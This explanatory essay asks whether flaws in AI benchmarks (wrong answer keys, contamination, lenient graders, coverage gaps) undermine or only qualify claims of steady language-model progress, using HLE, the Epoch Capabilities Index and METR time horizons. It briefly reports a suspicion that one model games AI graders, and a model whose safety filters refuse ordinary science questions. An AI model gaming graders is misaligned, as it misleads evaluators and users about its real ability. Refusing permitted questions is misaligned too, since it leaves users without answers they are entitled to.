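# Do gaps in AI benchmarks undermine or only qualify the claim that language models are steadily improving?

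## What a benchmark score shows, and what "steady progress" claims

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then write text or code in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of a few thousand exam questions, with one point for each answer that matches the key. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters and policymakers use these scores to judge how fast the field is advancing.

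Scores have risen with almost every new main model a developer releases. But the people who build and run the tests admit that some answer keys are wrong, that test questions leak into the text models learn from, and that the tests don't cover much of what people want from a model. How much these faults weaken the case for "steady progress" depends on what someone means by the phrase, because it covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

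A benchmark score matters as evidence of capability, meaning what a model can do across all tasks of a given kind, beyond the questions on the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", the ability of interest. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The problems are a sample of the many that could have been written, and an unrepresentative sample misleads. If a benchmark takes its questions from a calculator-free exam, the numbers will have been chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how the model handles large, awkward numbers.

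Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability that the test's makers say it measures. Bean, Hafner and colleagues illustrate it in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* with LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell quick players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Even if the games time players perfectly, those times are poor evidence of who is smarter.

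### From task to score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, is a simple case. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, including a question about how many paired tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe the procedure in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The tester sends the model each question with the same instruction to reason, give a final answer and state a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

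Even then, grading involves some discretion. Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), notes that a different grading model or prompt could change the verdict on edge cases, such as how much rounding to accept.

Other benchmarks need more software to run. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests commercial models, includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives a model three attempts at each of 66 command-line tasks and grades each attempt with pass-or-fail software tests. The harness is the software around the model during a test, meaning its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits, and it can change the score a good deal. hugobowne's web page of evaluation notes, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists two HLE results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview: 56.8% when the model could only reason, and 64.7% when it could also search the web and run code.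 That is a difference of 7.9 points for the same model on the same exam.

The scoring rule can matter even more. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, has safety filters that make it refuse some science questions. It scored 93.18% and ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. Either score could be the right one, depending on whether the reader wants to measure the model's knowledge or how often a customer would get a correct answer.

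The margin of error that Scale AI prints beside each score is small compared with effects of this size. With *n* questions and a share *p* correct, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 25.32% on 2,500 questions, that is 1.70 points, which matches the margin Scale AI gives. This margin covers only chance variation in which questions ended up in the test, and doesn't account for wrong answer keys, leaked answers or a generous harness.

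### Why benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks soon become too easy for the best models. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, came out in 2018, and within a year models had outscored non-expert humans on it. SuperGLUE replaced it in 2019. MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, stayed difficult for longer, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and by the start of 2025 the best models were above 90%.

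This condition is called saturation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, describes it as the problem of frontier models, the most capable of their day, quickly reaching near-perfect scores on existing tests. A saturated benchmark no longer distinguishes between those models. Their scores level off because there are few questions left to get right, so a flat line at the top isn't evidence that they have stopped improving.

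HLE was created because scores on MMLU had saturated. Nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote questions for a $500,000 prize pool. A question reached human reviewers only if the leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than guessing. About 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and two rounds of expert review reduced the number further. Phan and colleagues say that low scores at launch are partly by design, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A new model that is no better than the old ones but makes different mistakes will gain some points on a test made up of questions the old models failed.

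Scores have risen a lot since then. On the text-only questions, which leave out the 14% or so that come with an image, o3-mini scored 13.4% in early 2025. The best text-only score was 18.57% on 1 April 2025, on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), and 61.4% in September 2026. The rise from 13.4% to 61.4% is 48 points in about twenty months, and the filter at the start could explain a few of those points but not most of them.

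Published figures for the months between are harder to compare. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part, and that many leaderboards leave out models with tools. The best full-exam score on Scale AI's page in August 2025 was the 25.32% above. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives a record of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as of 12 February 2026, compared with around 90% for human experts in their own fields. Phan and colleagues had called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was only slightly too optimistic.

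In September 2026, HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis has since moved the original to its list of legacy tests. The leading model on HLE-Diamond, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 80.2%. That score does not continue the older HLE series, because the difference between 61.4% and 80.2% reflects both a better model and different questions.

### Five claims in one phrase

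Someone who looks at the HLE series and speaks of steady progress may mean any of these:

1. Newer models rank higher than older ones (order).
2. They improve across many different abilities (breadth).
3. They are as good as their scores say (level).
4. The rate of improvement is regular (pace).
5. The gains carry over to real work (usefulness).

The series is good evidence of the models' order, at least on this exam, because a difference of 48 points is far larger than a margin of error of about two. To order models across many exams, researchers use composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model.

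Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers many subjects, but every item is a closed academic question with a short answer, and the rules for contributors excluded open-ended questions. The HLE paper says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not alone suggest that a model could do research by itself.

Judging whether improvement is steady takes more than a first and a last score, because any two points lie on a straight line. It also takes a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvement, and there is no particular reason to think that going from 10% to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam takes the same improvement as going from 50% to 60%. The time horizon is one attempt at a more natural scale. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

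User complaints are evidence about how useful models are in practice. Bean and colleagues say in their article on high scores that benchmark results keep improving while real-world applications are much less effective. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a recent example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it very strong on extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and reports that most of the feedback has been negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz's impression of other people's reactions is weak evidence, and it comes from the first days after the release, but it shows how a model could move up the rankings and still disappoint its users.

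### What can go wrong with a score

The most obvious fault is a coverage gap, which is an ability or working condition that the benchmarks in use do not test. Artificial Analysis, for example, describes its main index as primarily text-based and English-language. Consistency is a less obvious gap, because most tests count a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed every time across repeated runs and close variants of the same task. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who needs the right answer every time.

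If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model loses points for answering correctly. HLE's organisers offered bounties for finding such errors, removed those that readers correctly flagged, and then finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has the opposite effect and rewards memory. Bean and colleagues consider it "basically inevitable", even if no developer cheats, because training sets are too large to clean thoroughly. HLE's makers keep a private set of questions to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones. This is a sensible safeguard, but as of August 2025 Scale AI was not reporting any scores on the private set. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. In the Mythos Preview test with tools, the testers blocked known sites that discuss HLE,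 and a second model searched the transcripts for answers that the block had missed.

Graders also make mistakes, and they can accept poor work or reject good work. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra aims for whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If he is right, its scores on tests with such graders will overstate its ability.

Another gap is that some benchmark tasks are unrealistic. An HLE question is complete and unambiguous and has one known answer, which is true of few problems in an office. The last gap is that tests have ceilings, so once models are near the top, further improvement cannot show up in the score.

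### When a gap undermines a claim

All of these faults are real, but to judge what they mean for progress, we have to ask how each one affects a specific claim. A gap undermines a claim if the observed scores would be about as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. It only qualifies the claim if the claim still holds with a narrower scope, a lower level or less precision.

Suppose an exam's full answer key appears online after an older model is trained but before a newer one is. The newer model then scores far higher, but it would have done so even without any new ability, so the result is almost no evidence that it is more capable. Now suppose instead that one in ten answers in the key is wrong, and that this hurts both models equally. Neither can score much above 90%, but the better model still scores higher. The errors therefore qualify claims about how well each model performs,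 but not about which is better.

For errors in the score itself, simple arithmetic makes this precise. Treat each observed score as the real score plus an error. Subtracting the older model's score from the newer one's gives:

observed gain = real gain + change in error

A constant error affects every generation about equally. It shifts the level of the scores and drops out of the gain. A growing error gets larger with each generation, and its growth passes for progress. The figures in this table are invented for illustration, in points out of 100:

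| Invented case | Observed scores | Real scores | Observed gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers add 10 points to both generations | 40 → 60 | 30 → 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Leaked answers add 2 points, then 15 | 32 → 65 | 30 → 50 | 33 | 20 |
| Only half of all passes are good work | 40 → 80 | 20 → 40 | 40 | 20 |

The real gain is 20 points in every case, but the observed gain ranges from 20 to 40. A constant leak makes both models look better than they are but leaves the observed gain accurate. When the leak grows, the observed gain is 33 points, 13 of which are not real improvement.

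The lenient grader wrongly passes the same share of work for both models, half of all passes, but its error doubles from 20 points to 40. Correcting for this error halves the gain from 40 points to 20, but the newer model still does twice as much good work as the older one, as the raw scores suggested. Whether such an error counts as constant depends on whether progress is measured in points or ratios.

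Errors can also hide progress. In another invented example, if 10% of the answer keys are wrong and a model never happens to match a wrong key, real scores of 50 and 90 appear as 45 and 81, so a gain of 40 points appears as 36. Errors alone are therefore no reason to mark progress down. We also need to know whether they inflate or shrink the measured gain, and whether they have increased.

The claims differ in how much error they can tolerate. Any error affects a claim about level. A claim about order is overturned only if the error grows by as much as the whole observed gain. In the second case of the table, leaks would have to add 2 points to the earlier score and 35 to the later one. Much smaller errors can distort a claim about pace. If three generations of models had real scores of 30, 40 and 50, and leaks added 2, 2 and 12 points, the observed scores would be 32, 42 and 62. A steady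 gain of 10 points per generation would then appear to double from 10 to 20.

This arithmetic does not measure breadth or usefulness. A score on exam questions, however carefully corrected, does not show how well a model does on abilities the exam leaves out. The obvious way to assess breadth is to check whether the scores of many models on many different benchmarks rise together.

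## Whether many benchmarks measure one rising ability

That check is difficult because most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Developers stop running old benchmarks once scores on them saturate, and few people run new benchmarks on outdated models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Simple averages would be misleading, since a model tested only on easy benchmarks would average higher than an equally capable model that was also tested on hard ones.

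Ho and colleagues get around this by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### From scores to a single scale

The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then:

expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

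The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The curve flattens near 100% when capability is well above difficulty and near 0% when it is well below. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs in between. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

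The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the expected scores. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, so its expected score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65 and an expected score of 93%, which is only ten points higher because the test is easy for both models.

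Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model's expected score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the expected score rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range. A steep benchmark is good at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner.

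The same capability score can correspond to very different benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning, with an ECI of about 142. The model scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. The formula can account for this gap because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. But it gives the more capable model the higher expected score on every benchmark, so if two models swap places from one benchmark to the next, it has to treat the reversal as noise.

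### How old and new benchmarks connect

Models that took several benchmarks provide the links between eras. In this invented example, all slopes are 1, and the scores in brackets are ones that nobody measured but that the formula implies:

| | Old test | Shared test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | (5%) |
| Newer model | (95%) | 73% | 27% |

With a slope of 1, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above the test's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it one unit below. On the shared test, the newer model is therefore two units ahead of the older one. The old test is one unit below the older model and the new test is one unit above the newer model, so the new test is four units harder than the old one. The single shared test is enough to work out how each model would do on the other's tests.

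An error on the shared test also distorts the estimates for the models and the other tests. If leaked answers had lifted the newer model from 50% to 73% on the shared test, its real lead would be one unit, half the lead calculated from the table, and the new test would look harder than it is. Real data contain many shared tests, so an error on one of them matters less. But if leaks affected most of the shared tests, the errors would not average out, and the index would overstate progress as the individual scores do.

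Ho and colleagues did not include release dates or the computing power that went into each model in their fit. Capability still rises over time, from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 2.65 for GPT-5 in August 2025. When they refitted the data 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the typical trend was almost the same. Some models score lower than earlier ones. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, has a capability of 2.09, compared with 2.28 for o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released about two months earlier.

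This is good evidence that newer models usually rank higher, but weaker evidence that the improvement is broad, because an index can rise while some ability declines, as long as the gains elsewhere are larger. Judging breadth requires knowing how well a single number for each model describes its scores, and in Ho and colleagues' data it does so fairly well. The fit uses 253 numbers to account for about 86% of the variation in 1,324 scores. Those numbers are a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, excluding the two fixed by WinoGrande. Straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fit about as well as the S-curve.

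The index also predicts a measure that did not go into it. It explains 85% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in the time horizons that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has estimated for many models. GPQA Diamond alone explains 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data is 62%. So the index is more informative than a typical single benchmark, at least about the software tasks that METR uses.

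### How closely benchmarks agree

Another way to look for a common ability is to compare benchmarks in pairs. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are: it is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Its write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and swaps the last two figures once.)

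The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that coding and mathematics are related skills. If they had little to do with each other, coding tests should correlate far more strongly with other coding tests than with mathematics tests. However, the correlations for individual pairs of benchmarks are not very reliable, because some pairs have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

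Principal component analysis examines all the benchmarks at once. With just two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If models that are good at one are good at the other, the dots lie close to a rising diagonal, and a model's position along that diagonal roughly indicates both scores. The analysis finds the line along which the dots spread out most, using one dimension for every benchmark. This line is the first component, and its strength is the share of the total variation that it explains. The second component is the line at right angles to the first that explains the largest share of the remaining variation.

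In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variation in scores. All its weights are positive, so a model scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks. Psychologists would call this a general factor. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the equivalent factor in human mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

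These percentages depend on the number of benchmarks. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K* of the variation. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60% with five benchmarks but 51% with forty. A figure of 90% from a handful of benchmarks may therefore not reflect a much stronger common ability than Epoch's 50%. The analysis also needs a complete table, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

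### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is only slightly stronger than what random data of the same shape would produce. Its largest positive weights are on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company. Its largest negative weights are on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 the lowest.

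Ho and colleagues see the same pattern in the errors of their fit. Claude models score higher than their estimated capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. A single index hides differences like these, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by keeping the benchmark difficulties from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from its scores in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

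For a buyer choosing between two current models, such differences could matter more than a few points of ECI. But they are small compared with the differences between generations. Claude and GPT models have both become much better at coding and mathematics, even if each is ahead of the other in some areas.

### One deep ability or many paid for separately

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers have to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once.

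Psychologists have argued over the same question for more than a century. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to explain it. Krakauer recounts that critics have replied since 1916 that the pattern also appears if each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. This middle position could also describe language models. Reading a question carefully and keeping track of a long argument are useful in most tests, and a model could get better at both without having a single general ability.

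The explanations lead us to expect similar results on existing benchmarks, but they have different implications for coverage gaps. Suppose nobody tests how well models negotiate. In the deep world, a model with a higher ECI should also negotiate better, so without a test we would only be unsure how good it is. In the contingent world, negotiating improves only if developers happened to train for it, so we could infer almost nothing about it from rising scores on twenty other tests.

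Epoch regards Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy data for particular industries if their models gained every ability without targeted training. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, and specialised data might also improve performance well outside the industry it came from.

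### What remains without release dates

Comparing models from different years inflates all these correlations. GPT-2 is worse than a current model on almost any test, so any two benchmarks that include both old and new models will rank the new ones higher. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. The models with a METR time horizon range from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, which guarantees high correlations. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other benchmarks can be lower.

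Many independent abilities would produce the same correlations between benchmark scores as one common ability would, if developers had improved them all over the same years. This is hardly an objection to the claim that models are improving across the board, because new models still beat old ones on nearly every test, which is what that claim means. But it is a reason not to infer a common ability that would also improve untested skills.

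Krakauer therefore removes the effect of time, using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Before the adjustment, the first component explains 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeps only each model's distance above or below it. Models that are better than others of their time on one benchmark still tend to be better on the rest. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks are positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explains 77% of the remaining variation. The five tests cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, so the pattern extends across subjects.

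Krakauer also compares models released close together. On four benchmarks, the first component explains 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among later models. Krakauer links this decline, the "fall" in the paper's title, to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do especially well on hard mathematics and science.

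The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to rule out chance. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times to see how large a first component chance alone would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, the shuffled data gave a first component of 64% or more in about one case in twenty. Four models would produce such a result by chance much more often, and Krakauer says the test cannot be applied to a group that small. The drop from 92% to 77% between the two earlier periods, on the set of five benchmarks, is better supported, but each of those groups has only seven models.

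Even a real fall in the share would not mean progress had become narrower. The share falls when models differ from one another in more ways, which can happen while all of them improve on every test.

Krakauer also claims that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Once the first component is removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative, and the average is −0.24. Most of this follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's scores has to add up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, so the result would look the same without any trade-off. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests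 some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

### Model size as the common cause

Large models released in 2024 were better at almost everything than small ones released the same month. Removing the effect of release date doesn't remove this difference, so the general factor that remains might largely reflect size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) tests this on far more models than Krakauer had. He uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and sorting out logical fallacies. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

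The average rank correlation between the tasks is 0.64. When Kearns fits an S-curve to predict each task's scores from model size and correlates the residuals, the average falls to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others. Parameter count is a crude measure of what goes into a model, because two models of equal size may have learned from very different amounts of data. The better-trained one will probably do better on most tasks.

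Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion caused by size. In a standard factor model, which explains scores by hidden variables, one factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In Kearns's own model, which adds size and an S-curve, no factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the thesis also reports a version with the S-curve and without size, where the split is 41%, 37% and 14%. So the S-curve breaks up the large factor, and adding size changes almost nothing. Kearns's model also allows the three factors to correlate, and all three rise with size, so they could easily be aspects of something more general. The model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

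An older study is similarly ambiguous. Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that a general factor explained about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models. Krakauer reports that they preferred the term general "achievement", because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge and there was little sign of an ability to reason about new problems. Kearns thinks their factor, too, is mostly a proxy for model size.

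If size does explain much of the general factor, the factor is harder to interpret as a form of intelligence, but claims about progress are weakened less. Even if models improved at sarcasm and logic together because developers made them larger, they still improved at both, and larger size improved performance even on tasks that nobody had targeted. This would be closer to the deep world than to the contingent one, for as long as developers can keep making models larger.

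### Benchmarks that developers do not advertise

Tests that developers have less reason to train for offer a more direct way to tell the two possibilities apart. Ho and colleagues divided recent benchmarks into two groups, counting a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. If developers mostly raised the scores they advertise, models should seem much more capable on the reported benchmarks than on the others.

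Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on nine reported benchmarks than on ten unreported ones, all from 2024 or later. This difference is small, about a ninth of the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random instead, differences of this size were common enough that the result was not statistically significant.

This is probably the best evidence in the paper that progress extends beyond the tests in developers' announcements. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could miss a moderate effect. The 0.12 is also an average over all the models, so it doesn't show whether the difference grew from one generation to the next, and only a growing difference would inflate a measured gain. Unreported benchmarks can also resemble what developers train on. Those in the dataset include story writing, computer-aided design and the factory-building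 game Factorio. A company that trains its models to write stories and code would raise some of those scores even if it didn't know the benchmarks existed.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single scale of ability fits even less well when it includes humans. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy but would do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25% and people with or working towards a PhD in another field scored 22%. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on the puzzles. A single ranking can't fit both groups, because whoever ranks higher is supposed to do better on every test.

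In 2026, researchers extended the index to deal with this. Their version estimates four abilities for each model and for each of nine groups of humans, and weights those abilities differently for each benchmark. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than average people but worse than experts. On agentic work, they roughly matched a skilled generalist.

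The four-ability version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than the single scale does, by about 1,000 points of log-probability, with a standard error of 33. Some of that advantage may come from the human groups, which the single scale was not designed to fit. The margin is still large, which suggests that a model's ECI leaves out real differences in what it can do.

It is less certain exactly what the four abilities are. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to be better than the one before, although the data can override the second assumption. All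 ten runs then found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic work.

The assumption about new releases makes the predictions only slightly more accurate, since a fit with four abilities and neither assumption does only about 107 points worse. But it matters a lot for how we can use the results, because a fit built on the expectation that later models are better isn't independent evidence that they are. This is clearest for the older question-answering tests. The benchmarks that most purely define that ability were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the positions of newer models come from the assumption rather than measurement, though newer models are very likely better at those tests too.

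### Abilities that nobody has tested

What we can infer about such untested abilities depends on how similar they are to tested ones. The evidence rules out an extreme version of the contingent world, in which scores on each benchmark rise only because somebody trained for it. Models that do well on one test compared with others of their time usually do well on other tests too, and they do nearly as well on benchmarks that developers don't report. An extreme version of the deep world doesn't fit the evidence either, given Claudiness and the four-ability results. So it is reasonable to expect newer models to do better than older ones on a new coding or science test. The general factor gives much weaker grounds for expecting improvement in an ability quite unlike anything in the existing benchmarks.

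To test this, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure the answers have not leaked, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. Epoch AI's own EBR-bench might be a candidate. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it uses a complex board game to test whether a model can learn from experience, and early results suggest that models struggle.

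The useful result would be how the models rank, because a very hard test gives low scores whether or not the general factor extends to it. If models with a higher ECI also learn the game faster, the general factor extends beyond the tests used to find it. If the ranking is unrelated to the ECI, models have been getting better at many things without getting better at this one. A firm conclusion would require several such tests, because people tend to notice the benchmarks on which the best models do badly. Outsiders also can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model when they don't know what it was trained on.

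## Trend lines, and whether their pace means anything

Scores that rise together can rise smoothly, in bursts or more and more slowly. To judge the pace, researchers plot models' results against their release dates and fit a line. The best-known trend line uses METR's time horizons. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Most people know roughly what a two-hour job is, whereas a score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the test.

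### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single-step tasks, known as SWAA, that take a person no more than about 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST and take a person between about a minute and 30 hours. The last five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Every task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.

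METR times its tasks by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to work as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

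A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), *t* is the time the task takes a person, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A computer finds the *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and failures.

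Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a horizon of 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, it has a 74% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks at the horizon, rather than all being near 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

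### Faster since 2024

METR's estimates for some leading models are:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

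The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite in January. It also reports that the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days since 2024. These rates are equivalent to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. As a result, strong models' curves crossed 50% at too long a task length. METR says the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day pace, so it barely changes the trend. METR's *Notes*, which run to mid-November 2026, contain no later correction.

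The ECI trend has also steepened. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, about 90% faster than before April 2024, which puts the earlier rate at roughly eight points a year. On both measures, then, progress hasn't been steady in the sense of keeping the same rate every year, because it has sped up.

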